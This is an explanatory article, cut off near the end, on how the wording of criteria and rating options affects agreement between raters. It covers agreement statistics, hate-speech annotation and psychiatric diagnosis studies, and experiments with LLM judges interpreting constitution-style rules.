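# How clear criteria and distinct rating options affect agreement between raters

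## What rater agreement is, how it is measured, and why wording affects it

Rater agreement is the extent to which raters who judge the same things independently give them the same ratings. It matters wherever a quality has to be judged because it cannot be measured directly. Examiners mark essays, radiologists grade scans, moderators label posts as abusive or harmless, and large language models now score much of what other language models write. People who rely on such ratings treat agreement as a first sign that a rating depends on the thing being rated and not on the rater.

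Raters disagree partly because they differ in skill, care and taste, and because some items are close calls for anyone. They also disagree when the criteria are ambiguous or the rating options overlap. Whoever wrote the criteria and options can rewrite them to address these last two causes.

### One essay and three raters

Suppose two teachers, Anna and Ben, each read a pupil's essay and rate it for "clarity" as poor, fair, good or excellent. Their school also gives the essay and the same instructions to a language model. Anna and the model pick "good", and Ben picks "fair".

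Anna, Ben and the model are the raters, and the essay is the item. "The essay is clear" is the criterion, the statement of what a rater is to assess, and the four words are the rating options. The school might also attach an anchor to each option, which is a description or sample essay that shows what belongs there. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a rubric as criteria together with descriptions of the levels of performance. It distinguishes holistic rubrics, which use one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which give each criterion a separate score (clarity, use of evidence, spelling). A language model that rates items is called an LLM judge or, in some papers, an "autorater".

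### The steps of a rating

A rating breaks down into four steps. Anna reads the criterion and decides what "clarity" means. She reads the essay and forms an impression of how clear it is in that sense. She compares her impression with a cut-off, the level of quality at which she moves from one option to the next. Then she picks the option whose label seems to fit. Real raters probably run these steps together, and a language model may not go through them internally. Separating the steps is still useful because different wording problems affect different steps.

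Raters can disagree because they interpret the same criterion differently. Anna may take "clarity" to mean plain sentences, while Ben takes it to mean an orderly argument. If an essay has short, plain sentences and a muddled argument, they will disagree about it however carefully they rate. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, call a task ambiguous when it gives too little information to identify a single interpretation. Their example asks raters whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may hear a fond name for a Green Bay Packers football fan and answer no. A Dutch rater may hear a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The ambiguity is partly in the sentence being rated, but the instruction could have prevented the disagreement by stating whose understanding counts. Rules for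 AI systems have the same problem. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model told to "minimize harm" could count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well, and could switch between these interpretations unpredictably.

Two raters can interpret a criterion the same way and form the same impression of an essay, yet rate it differently because the cut-off between ratings is vague. Anna and Ben might both take "clear" to mean that a reader can follow the argument at first reading, and both notice that two paragraphs need a second look. They can still differ over whether two such paragraphs are too many for "good", because the criterion doesn't tell them. Guerdan and colleagues describe a vague task as one that does not indicate where to draw the line.

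Overlapping options can cause disagreement when raters pick a label. If the school had offered "mostly clear" and "clear with some lapses", Anna and Ben could agree on everything before that step and still choose different labels, since both labels describe the essay.

In the remaining step, the rater judges the item. Tiredness, haste and lack of knowledge can impair this judgment, and rewording the criterion does little to address them directly.

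Ambiguity, vagueness and overlap each produce a different pattern of disagreement and need a different remedy. Ambiguity produces disagreement wherever the possible readings lead to different ratings. This can happen even on items that every rater considers extreme, because an item can be superb on one reading and dreadful on another. Vagueness produces disagreement near the border between options. Overlap produces disagreement between the options that overlap, and a single rater may well choose differently on a second pass. A definition that picks one reading removes the ambiguity but may leave the border between options just as vague. For example, "Clarity means that the argument is easy to follow" has one main reading but no cut-off.

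A criterion can be both ambiguous and vague. Either problem leaves some items with more than one correct response, which Guerdan and colleagues call "task indeterminacy." Some designs therefore let raters mark every option they find reasonable (a response set) instead of forcing them to choose one.

### A simple model of cut-offs

A small model shows how vagueness turns into disagreement. It is an illustration and not an empirical finding.

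In a simple model, every essay has a position on a single scale of quality, and all raters see a given essay at the same position. Each rater must choose pass or fail, and passes the essay if it lies above their own cut-off. The cut-offs vary between raters, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. A vague criterion gives a larger s than one that specifies where the cut-off should be.

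A rater passes an essay if the rater's cut-off lies below it. For an essay at distance d above the average cut-off, a randomly chosen rater does this with probability p = Φ(d/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Two raters chosen independently disagree if one passes the essay and the other fails it. This can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1−p), so they disagree with probability 2p(1−p). By symmetry, the probability of disagreement is the same for an essay at distance d below the average cut-off.

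| Distance of the essay from the average cut-off (d) | Disagreement at s = 1 | Disagreement at s = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 27% |
| 1 | 27% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | under 0.1% |

At d = 1, halving the spread of the cut-offs reduces disagreement from 27% to about 4%. At d = 0 it has no effect, because half the raters have a cut-off above the essay and half below, however tightly the cut-offs cluster. So clearer criteria help least on truly borderline items. They also help little, in absolute terms, on items so good or so bad that raters already agreed. They help most on items between these extremes.

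Two raters in this model disagree about exactly the essays that lie between their cut-offs. The average gap between two cut-offs drawn from the bell curve is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. If essays lie evenly along the line from −3 to +3, a random pair of raters will disagree on about 19% of them at s = 1 and about 9% at s = 0.5, so halving the spread halves the disagreement. The same rewording would produce a smaller relative improvement in a collection made up mostly of close calls, such as when someone tests a new rubric only on items that raters found difficult.

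The model makes the strong assumptions that all raters see the item the same way, that they read the criterion the same way, that there are only two options, and that raters' cut-offs are independent. Relaxing the assumption that raters see the item the same way changes the results considerably. If each rater's impression also carries an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation e, the effective spread becomes √(s² + e²). With e = 1, halving s from 1 to 0.5 lowers disagreement at d = 1 only from 36% to 30%. Better wording of the cut-off therefore cannot reduce disagreement much when raters see the item differently.

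Independence is especially doubtful for LLM judges. Models trained on similar data may well have similar cut-offs, which would make them agree more than the formula predicts for reasons unrelated to the criterion.

The model must be changed to account for ambiguity, because raters who interpret a criterion differently place the same essay at different points, perhaps on different lines. Suppose half the raters take "clarity" to mean plain sentences and place the essay far above the cut-off, while the other half take it to mean orderly argument and place it far below. Two randomly chosen raters then disagree half the time. Reducing s doesn't reduce this disagreement, since none of the raters were unsure where the cut-off was.

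### Counting matches and correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same rating. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many options there are and how often raters use each. If two raters each passed 90% of essays at random, they would agree on about 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, tries to correct for this. It compares observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that two raters would reach if each kept their own overall rate of using each option but assigned the ratings independently of the other rater, p_e:

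κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below that level.

In a hypothetical example, Anna and Ben each mark the same 100 essays pass or fail, and each passes 80. They both pass 70 essays, both fail 10, and split on the other 20, so observed agreement is 0.80. By chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.68 and kappa is 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. In a second set of 100 essays, each passes 50. They both pass 40, both fail 40, and again split on 20.

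| | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each rater passes 80 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| Each rater passes 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Percent agreement is the same in both rows, but kappa differs. Statisticians call the extreme form of this the kappa paradox. When nearly all items belong under one option, a few disagreements can push kappa towards zero even though the raters almost always agree. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show why people still use kappa with an example in which 10 of 100 items meet a criterion according to the human rater. A judge that finds 5 of the 10 and makes no other error has 95% agreement and a kappa of about 0.64. A judge that always answers "not met" has 90% agreement and a kappa of 0, so kappa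 distinguishes the two judges much more clearly than percent agreement does.

Kappa's estimate of chance agreement can still be criticized, because unsure raters do not usually guess at random in proportion to their overall pass rate, and in the cut-off model nobody guesses at all. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures in language research, lists Gwet's AC1 as an alternative that computes expected agreement differently and is more stable when one option dominates. A kappa value depends on the rubric, the raters and the items together, so the same teachers with the same rubric will get a lower kappa on a class where nearly everyone writes clearly. Comparing kappa before and after a rewording therefore requires the same items, or at least a similar mix. Merging two options also complicates the comparison, since it can never lower percent agreement but can raise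 or lower kappa.

Percent agreement and kappa also have to be calculated on the same items to be comparable, and published comparisons sometimes use different ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts had chosen the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. They report that a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. But their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that humans called ties, and their kappa appears to include them. Chance agreement would have to be about 0.71 to explain the whole gap. It would be only about one third if the three outcomes were used roughly equally, which is how Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench. Most of the gap probably comes from the ties, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure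 how much chance inflates raw agreement, though it is still a fair warning about headline agreement figures.

Kappa also does not show the direction of disagreement. In the balanced example, Anna passed 10 essays that Ben failed, and Ben passed 10 that Anna failed. Suppose instead that Anna passes 50 essays and Ben passes only 30, all of them among Anna's 50. They still disagree on 20 essays, chance agreement is still 0.50, and kappa is still 0.60. But the cut-off model predicts this second pattern, and not the first, when two raters see the essays identically and one is stricter. Readers need the full two-by-two table of counts to tell the patterns apart, which is one reason Rao and Callison-Burch ask researchers to publish it.

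On yes/no ratings, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall (tau-b) correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number, so reporting more than one of them adds no information. Kappa equals that number when the two raters have the same pass rate and is closer to zero when they don't. For Anna and Ben, who is stricter, the correlation is about 0.65 and kappa is 0.60.

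### More than two options, more than two raters

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between "good" and "excellent" as heavily as one between "poor" and "excellent". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a four-option scale, a one-step disagreement counts a third as much as a three-step disagreement with linear weights, and a ninth as much with quadratic weights. Quadratic weights give one-step disagreements so little weight that kappa can be high even when raters seldom pick the same option.

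Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is how much the raters actually disagreed and D_e is how much they would disagree if ratings were matched to items by chance. The researcher supplies a rule for how far apart two ratings are, so alpha works for unordered categories, ordered scales and numbers. It can be used with any number of raters, even if some raters skipped items. Fleiss' kappa also handles many raters, but it needs the same number of ratings for every item. On complete yes/no data, the two measures give nearly the same value. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate that with three raters, 100 items and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, alpha is higher by about 0.001.

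The intraclass correlation suits numerical marks. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For essay marks, the variance of interest is the real difference between essays, and the rest comes from raters and random error. When raters differ in severity, the coefficient has two main versions: consistency, which ignores a constant difference between raters, and absolute agreement, which counts it as error. Suppose the real differences between essays have a variance of 1, random error has a variance of 0.25, and Ben always marks one point lower than Anna. Consistency is 1/1.25 = 0.80. The one-point gap adds a variance of 0.5, so absolute agreement is 1/1.75 = 0.57. Liljequist and colleagues advise researchers to compute both. Nearly equal values mean that no rater is systematically severe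 or lenient, while a clearly higher consistency value means that at least one rater is. Like kappa, the coefficient depends on the items being rated. Very similar essays give a low value even with good raters, because there is little real difference to detect.

Kendall's tau measures only how similarly two raters order the essays. It is the number of pairs of essays that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The tau-b version adjusts for ties, which are common when the scale has few options. Spearman's correlation measures much the same thing by correlating the raters' ranks.

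Rank correlation can be high while exact agreement is low, because two raters can share an ordering and still use the scale differently. If Anna gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 and Ben gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, they agree on none of the marks and tau is 1. Much milder versions turn up in real data. In the *Autorubric* experiments, Rao and Callison-Burch had the model Gemini 3 Flash rate 100 chatbot conversations on four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness. It matched the reference rating exactly on only 38–58% of conversations, depending on the criterion. It came within one step on 85–93%, and the rank correlations ran from 0.70 to 0.79. The judge mostly had the order right and tended towards the ends of the scale. (A language model had also written the reference ratings, so these figures do not show how well the judge matches people.)

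Comparing the two kinds of statistic can help explain why raters disagree. If raters rank items alike but assign different ratings, they probably apply different cut-offs. If their rankings also differ, they see the items differently or interpret the criterion differently. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, applies this reasoning to three LLM judges that each rated 200 samples per measure. On one measure, noise sensitivity, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.42. Across the measures, the Spearman correlations were nearly identical to the alphas, which suggests that the judges ordered the samples differently and did not just differ in severity.

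Entropy across raters measures how divided a panel is on one item. If a fraction p_k of the panel picks option k, the entropy is −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. A unanimous panel scores 0, a panel of ten that splits nine to one scores 0.47 bits, and an even split between two options scores 1 bit. He et al. use it to measure how much a panel of interpreters disagrees about whether a response complies with a rule. Because entropy is calculated separately for each item, it can show which items raters disagree on, while an overall coefficient averages across items. It does not correct for chance, and it gives a split between "poor" and "excellent" the same score as the same split between "good" and "excellent".

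Pooling decisions across criteria can also hide a criterion that is close to useless because raters agree on it little more than they would by chance. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with two criteria. One applies to 80% of items and has a kappa of 0.9, and the other applies to 5% and has a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55.

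Many papers repeat a 1977 scale that calls a kappa of 0.41–0.60 "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 "substantial". James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds, and recommends reporting confidence intervals, which show how much of an apparent difference could be sampling error. Because kappa varies so much with the mix of items, the labels tell readers little unless they also know the mix.

### Agreement without validity

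All these statistics compare raters with each other. Raters can agree and still give ratings that are not valid, meaning ratings that do not capture what the instrument was meant to measure.

In the cut-off model, disagreement depends on the spread of the cut-offs and on how far items lie from the average cut-off, not on whether that average is in the right place. If a new rubric persuades every teacher to fail any essay with a sentence of more than 25 words, s drops almost to zero and agreement rises sharply, but the school is now measuring sentence length. Guerdan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a guideline tells raters to label a comment derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has one determinate answer, but the ratings are only as good as the list. Any way of removing ambiguity carries the same risk, because a definition that makes all raters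 adopt one reading raises agreement whether or not it is the reading the school intended.

A rater's agreement with itself proves even less, because a consistent bias also produces consistent verdicts. Norman and colleagues had LLM judges compare pairs of answers repeatedly, and showed each pair in both orders. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts from run to run, with a test–retest reliability of 0.95 or more. Yet swapping the answers revealed that position had a marked effect on which one won. Across both orders, a judge that ignores position should choose the first answer as often as the second, but these two models deviated from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

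Agreement between different judges is better evidence, but the judges may share a bias. In one part of *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five LLM judges. They correlated the ratings from each pair of raters, within and across the two groups.

| Criterion | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
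| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content), the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high. Random error does not explain this. If judges and people were measuring the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between the groups should be close to the geometric mean of the correlations within them, about 0.36 on both criteria. The shortfall means that the judges share something that the people do not, which could be a different reading of the criterion or a taste in prose. We cannot tell which from the correlations.

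The third criterion, task quality, asked about constraints that a rater could check, and the judges reached 88% of the human level on it. This fits the idea that a checkable criterion leaves less room for personal interpretation. But it is only one such criterion, and it may also differ from the other two in other ways.

Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. The people in this study correlated with each other at only 0.36 on two of the three criteria, so one person's ratings are a weak predictor of another's. Low agreement does not always mean the ratings are bad. James points out that it may reflect real ambiguity in the material or real differences in interpretation, while biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement. If an item has one right answer, two raters who disagree cannot both be correct, so disagreement limits how accurate they can be on average. This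 limit does not apply to items with several defensible answers, such as the Cheesehead sentence, and an instrument that forces everyone to the same answer on such items hides the fact that other answers are defensible.

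## Wording criteria so that raters read them the same way

The criterion "The essay is clear" left Anna and Ben to decide what "clear" meant and how clear an essay had to be to meet it. Whoever writes a criterion can settle both questions for them. The writer can also tell raters what to do in hard cases, phrase the criterion so that "yes" means what raters expect, and give a rule for interpreting anything the text leaves open.

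### Rewriting "The essay is clear"

Suppose the school needs only a pass or a fail for clarity. It might start by defining a clear essay as one whose argument a reader can follow. This rules out Anna's reading of clarity as plain sentences. A definition helps only if raters disagree less about its words than about the term it defines, so defining "clear" as "lucid" would not help.

The school could supply the missing cut-off by adding that a reader should not have to reread more than one paragraph. Teachers would still differ a little, because some readers get lost more easily than others, but they would no longer have to choose the cut-off themselves.

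Some hard cases are predictable, such as unfinished essays and essays whose argument is easy to follow but wrong. Without instructions for scoring these, each teacher will make up their own rule.

No list of cases is complete, so the school also needs a rule of interpretation. Teachers could treat anything the criterion doesn't mention as irrelevant, or they could ask what the criterion is for. Faced with illegible handwriting, a teacher who follows the text would ignore it, and a teacher who follows the purpose would fail the essay because nobody can follow the argument. Either policy should produce more agreement than leaving the choice to each teacher. The finished criterion might read:

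> Pass the essay if a pupil in the same year could follow its argument while rereading no more than one paragraph. Ignore spelling and whether the argument is correct. If the essay is unfinished, judge what is there. For anything else, ask whether it would stop that pupil from following the argument.

Each of these sentences also changes what the school measures. For example, teachers who thought that clarity included correct spelling must now ignore spelling when they rate clarity.

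### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

Studies of hate speech give some of the clearest evidence on how definitions affect agreement, because researchers have varied the instructions while keeping the items the same. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 56 people to one of two online surveys about the same 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. Twenty-five people saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone judged whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was on a six-point scale.

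Agreement was very low with or without the definition. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. People clearly read the definition, though, because those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who didn't. They also nearly always treated hate speech and speech that Twitter should ban as the same thing, giving different answers to those two questions in only 18 of 500 cases.

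Twitter's definition covered attacks and threats against people on the basis of race, religion and similar characteristics. It probably replaced one hard judgment with another. Ross and colleagues give "the refugees will live off our money" as an example of an unfair generalization that may or may not be hate speech. A rater who is unsure about it must now decide whether it is a direct attack, which is no easier. The two groups also ranked the tweets similarly, with a correlation of 0.895 between the shares of people in each group who called a tweet hate speech. The study was small enough to miss a modest gain in agreement, but it shows that a definition can change raters' answers without making them agree more.

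Detailed guidelines led to much higher agreement in an experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), reported in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions. The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition (abuse that targets a protected group, or someone for belonging to one). The third answered the same question as the second, using detailed guidelines.

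| Instructions | Average percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters given a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their opinions. People in both groups also tended to disagree among themselves about the same posts, so Röttger and colleagues concluded that raters with only a short definition fall back on their own views.

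The raters with guidelines used the two labels about as unevenly as the other groups did, but agreed much more about which posts should get which label. Their higher agreement therefore did not come from guidelines so strict or so lax that nearly every post got the same label. Their published percent agreement and kappa imply a chance agreement of (0.937 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.71. With two labels, chance agreement is q² + (1 − q)², where q is the share of ratings that use the rarer label, so q is about 17%. The same calculation gives about 20% for each of the other groups.

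The result is more striking because Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. In the cut-off model, narrowing the spread of cut-offs does little to raise agreement on items close to the average cut-off. The jump from 74% to 94% therefore suggests that the guidelines, besides making raters more precise, gave them a different question to answer or moved the cut-off away from these posts. However, the experiment compares whole sets of instructions, so it can't show which parts of the guidelines caused the increase.

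Röttger and colleagues use the experiment to separate two aims. Prescriptive instructions ask every rater to apply one belief, which the guidelines spell out. A social media company needs this kind to enforce a content policy. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own beliefs, as a survey does, which is what a researcher needs to study how people perceive hatred. Giving raters only a brief definition achieves neither aim. Under prescriptive instructions, disagreement shows that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap. Under descriptive instructions, it may reflect real differences in belief or error, and agreement statistics can't separate the two.

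Prescriptive guidelines also put the chosen belief in writing so that other people can challenge it, which may be necessary even if the raters agree closely.

### Explicit criteria in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have tried explicit criteria on a much larger scale. In the 1970s, a joint American and British project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones did. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association responded to such problems with the third edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-III, which gave explicit criteria for each disorder. Its field trials reported much higher agreement than earlier studies had found, but the trials for the fifth edition, DSM-5, did not report a similar improvement.

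Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) compare kappas in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*. The earliest come from a 1974 re-analysis by Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss.

| Diagnosis | 1974 re-analysis | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mood disorders | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.56 (bipolar I), 0.28 (major depression) |
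| Anxiety disorders | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 (generalized anxiety disorder) |

The DSM-III and DSM-5 field trials measured different things, as Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) explain in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, so their results don't show that explicit criteria worked in 1980 and had stopped working by 2013. The DSM-III figures probably make the criteria look more reliable than they were. For a third of the patients, two clinicians rated the same interview, so they heard the same answers. Many diagnoses had fewer than six patients, and the researchers merged these into broad groups before calculating kappa. They gave no confidence intervals. The DSM-5 trials were a harder test because two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, and the researchers kept patients who had several disorders or an unclear picture.

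Neither comparison shows what the criteria contributed, because neither trial had a control group of clinicians who diagnosed the same patients without them. Earlier results were mixed. Boberg and colleagues also list a 1977 study with explicit criteria, in which kappa was 0.58 for schizophrenia, almost the same as in the 1974 re-analysis, but 0.76 for anxiety.

Agreement in the DSM-5 trials varied between sites even though all the clinicians used the same criteria. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For borderline personality disorder, it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. The confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. The gaps must come from something other than the wording, such as the patients or the clinicians' training.

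Wording still seems to matter for some diagnoses. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, a commentary published with the results, points out that the working group left the criteria for major depression unchanged from the previous edition, and that these criteria cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. A criterion can specify which symptoms to count and still group very different patients together.

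Raters also have to use the criteria. Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases, choosing from a list of 30 disorders in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification. Each doctor received up to two of nine cases. Doctors given the same case read the same text, which removes differences between interviews, yet alpha was only 0.48, and two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. They mostly agreed on textbook cases, with 94% recognizing bipolar disorder in one and 92% recognizing obsessive–compulsive disorder in another. In a case that the researchers had written as schizophrenia, 41% of the doctors diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% diagnosed schizophrenia.

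When a patient has symptoms of several disorders, ICD-10 gives precedence to the one that ranks higher in its classification. Boberg and colleagues found that doctors did not apply this rule consistently, and that years of experience made no significant difference to agreement. The doctors were not instructed to work through the criteria step by step, so the survey measures how they diagnose in practice rather than how well the criteria work when followed. Still, the result suggests that raters using a rubric may not consult the definition of a concept they think they know.

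### Fifty-six rules and five models

An LLM judge receives the criterion in its prompt for every rating, but different models may still interpret it differently. He and colleagues tested this with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution, a list of principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its models in 2023. The original principles are instructions to choose the better of two responses. The researchers reworded them as requirements for a single response, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) then judged whether chatbot responses in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, met these requirements.

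For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most often on a rule that the response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They failed to reach consensus on 94% of conversations for that rule, compared with 24% for a rule about opposing torture and 21% for one about freedom of thought and religion.

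One likely cause of disagreement is that nobody told the models what to do when a rule's subject doesn't come up. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets a correct one, and a model must judge whether the response clearly recognizes a right to universal equality. A literal reader would answer no because the response never mentions equality, while a reader who thinks the rule matters only where equality is at stake would answer yes. He et al. note that training methods based on constitutions do not explicitly check whether a rule applies. The writer of a rule could foresee this case and cover it in one sentence.

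He and colleagues tried a more general remedy by giving all five models the same strategy for interpreting rules. The models judged 5,000 conversations under each of the five rules that had divided them most, with either no guidance or one of 12 strategies, most adapted from principles that American judges use to read statutes. Under the "narrow" strategy, for example, the models were to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at a purpose. Under the "broad" strategy, they were to serve the purpose even if that meant departing from the literal text. The table shows the average entropy for each rule without guidance and under the strategy that reduced it most. With five models, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 and a three-to-two split has 0.97.

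| Rule, shortened | No guidance | Best strategy | What the best strategy told the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Treat any list in the rule as complete |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Assume that every word adds something |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Treat any list in the rule as complete |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Serve the purpose, or reconcile the parts (a tie) |
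| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | Reconcile the parts of the rule |

Guidance lowered average disagreement in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and strategy, though sometimes only slightly. No strategy was best for every rule. The broad strategy was among the best for the rule on assumptions about the user, but it slightly increased disagreement on the rule about human control.

The content of the strategies can't explain all of this. One strategy told the models that a word repeated in a rule keeps the same meaning throughout. The rule about human control is a single sentence, "Your response must demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control", and no word in it appears twice. Entropy still fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Unlike the prompt without guidance, the prompts that contained a strategy also warned the models that many rules have ambiguities a judge must resolve. That warning alone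 may have made the models more alike, but He and colleagues did not test it separately.

Guidance also created some disagreement. For the rule about humanity's benefit, entropy rose on conversations where the models had been unanimous. Under every strategy but one, the average rise was larger than the average fall on conversations that had divided the models. The overall average still fell because the models had been unanimous on so few conversations.

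### Rewriting the rules

He and colleagues also rewrote rules. They gave one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, each of the 12 strategies in turn so that it could stand in for 12 interpreters. They picked the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most and had a smaller model propose new wordings. In one version, they prompted the smaller model with conversations that had caused disagreement and kept the proposal with the lowest entropy. In another, they trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding low entropy and closeness to the original text. They then tested the revisions on 5,000 new conversations.

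These three pairs come from the reinforcement learning version. Each wording follows the words "Your response must".

| Original | Revision | Entropy before | Entropy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment | not promote or condone torture, slavery, cruelty, inhuman treatment, or degrading treatment | 0.265 | 0.027 |
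| respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation, family, property rights, and rights of association | not infringe upon anyone's privacy, independence, reputation, family, property rights, or rights of association | 0.345 | 0.096 |

Entropy for the other two rules fell from 0.317 to 0.051 (freedom of thought and religion) and from 0.337 to 0.016 (long-term risks). With 12 interpreters, the smallest possible disagreement is eleven to one, which has an entropy of 0.41. An average of 0.033 across the two rules therefore means that the interpreters were unanimous on at least 92% of conversations.

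The revision of the torture rule shows how agreement can rise this much. The original rule requires a response to oppose torture, while the revision only forbids promoting it. (He and colleagues reverse this change in their discussion, but their list of original rules and their tables of revisions show that the duty to oppose torture was removed, not added.) Almost every ordinary conversation meets the revised rule. For example, a response that contains only a spreadsheet formula doesn't promote torture on any reading, so the interpreters no longer have to decide whether silence counts as opposition.

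The rules on privacy and on freedom of thought changed in the same way, from "must respect" to a prohibition. The revised torture rule is an improvement if the aim was to catch responses that endorse torture, but not if the aim was to have the model speak up against torture, because the revision no longer requires that.

He and colleagues don't report pass rates, which would help show how much of the gain is of this kind, and entropy, unlike kappa, doesn't adjust for them. A better test would use conversations in which a good share of the responses break the rule.

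One model with 12 prompts may also be a poor substitute for 12 raters. The five models disagreed about the equality rule on 94% of conversations, yet it was the most stable of all 56 rules when Qwen2.5-32B judged it under different strategies. He and colleagues chose to rewrite the rules on torture and freedom of thought, which were among those the five models had agreed on most. One model's sensitivity to prompts seems to be a largely different problem from disagreement between models. The rewriting addressed sensitivity to prompts, and He and colleagues did not test whether it also reduces disagreement between models.

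Seven people scored whether each revision kept the original rule's meaning, giving 1 if it mostly did, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The average score was 1.00 for the threats rule, 0.71 for the privacy rule and 0.43 for the torture rule. The procedure that relied on prompting alone did much worse. It turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme" that teaches positive behavior, which averaged −0.86. The procedure had selected this revision because the interpreters agreed about it, which is easy when they only have to judge whether a response contains a song.

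### Disagreement over a detailed specification

One-sentence rules may be too short. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, is more detailed, with general principles, specific rules and worked examples. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. The responses were to difficult requests, which the researchers had generated to force a choice between two values.

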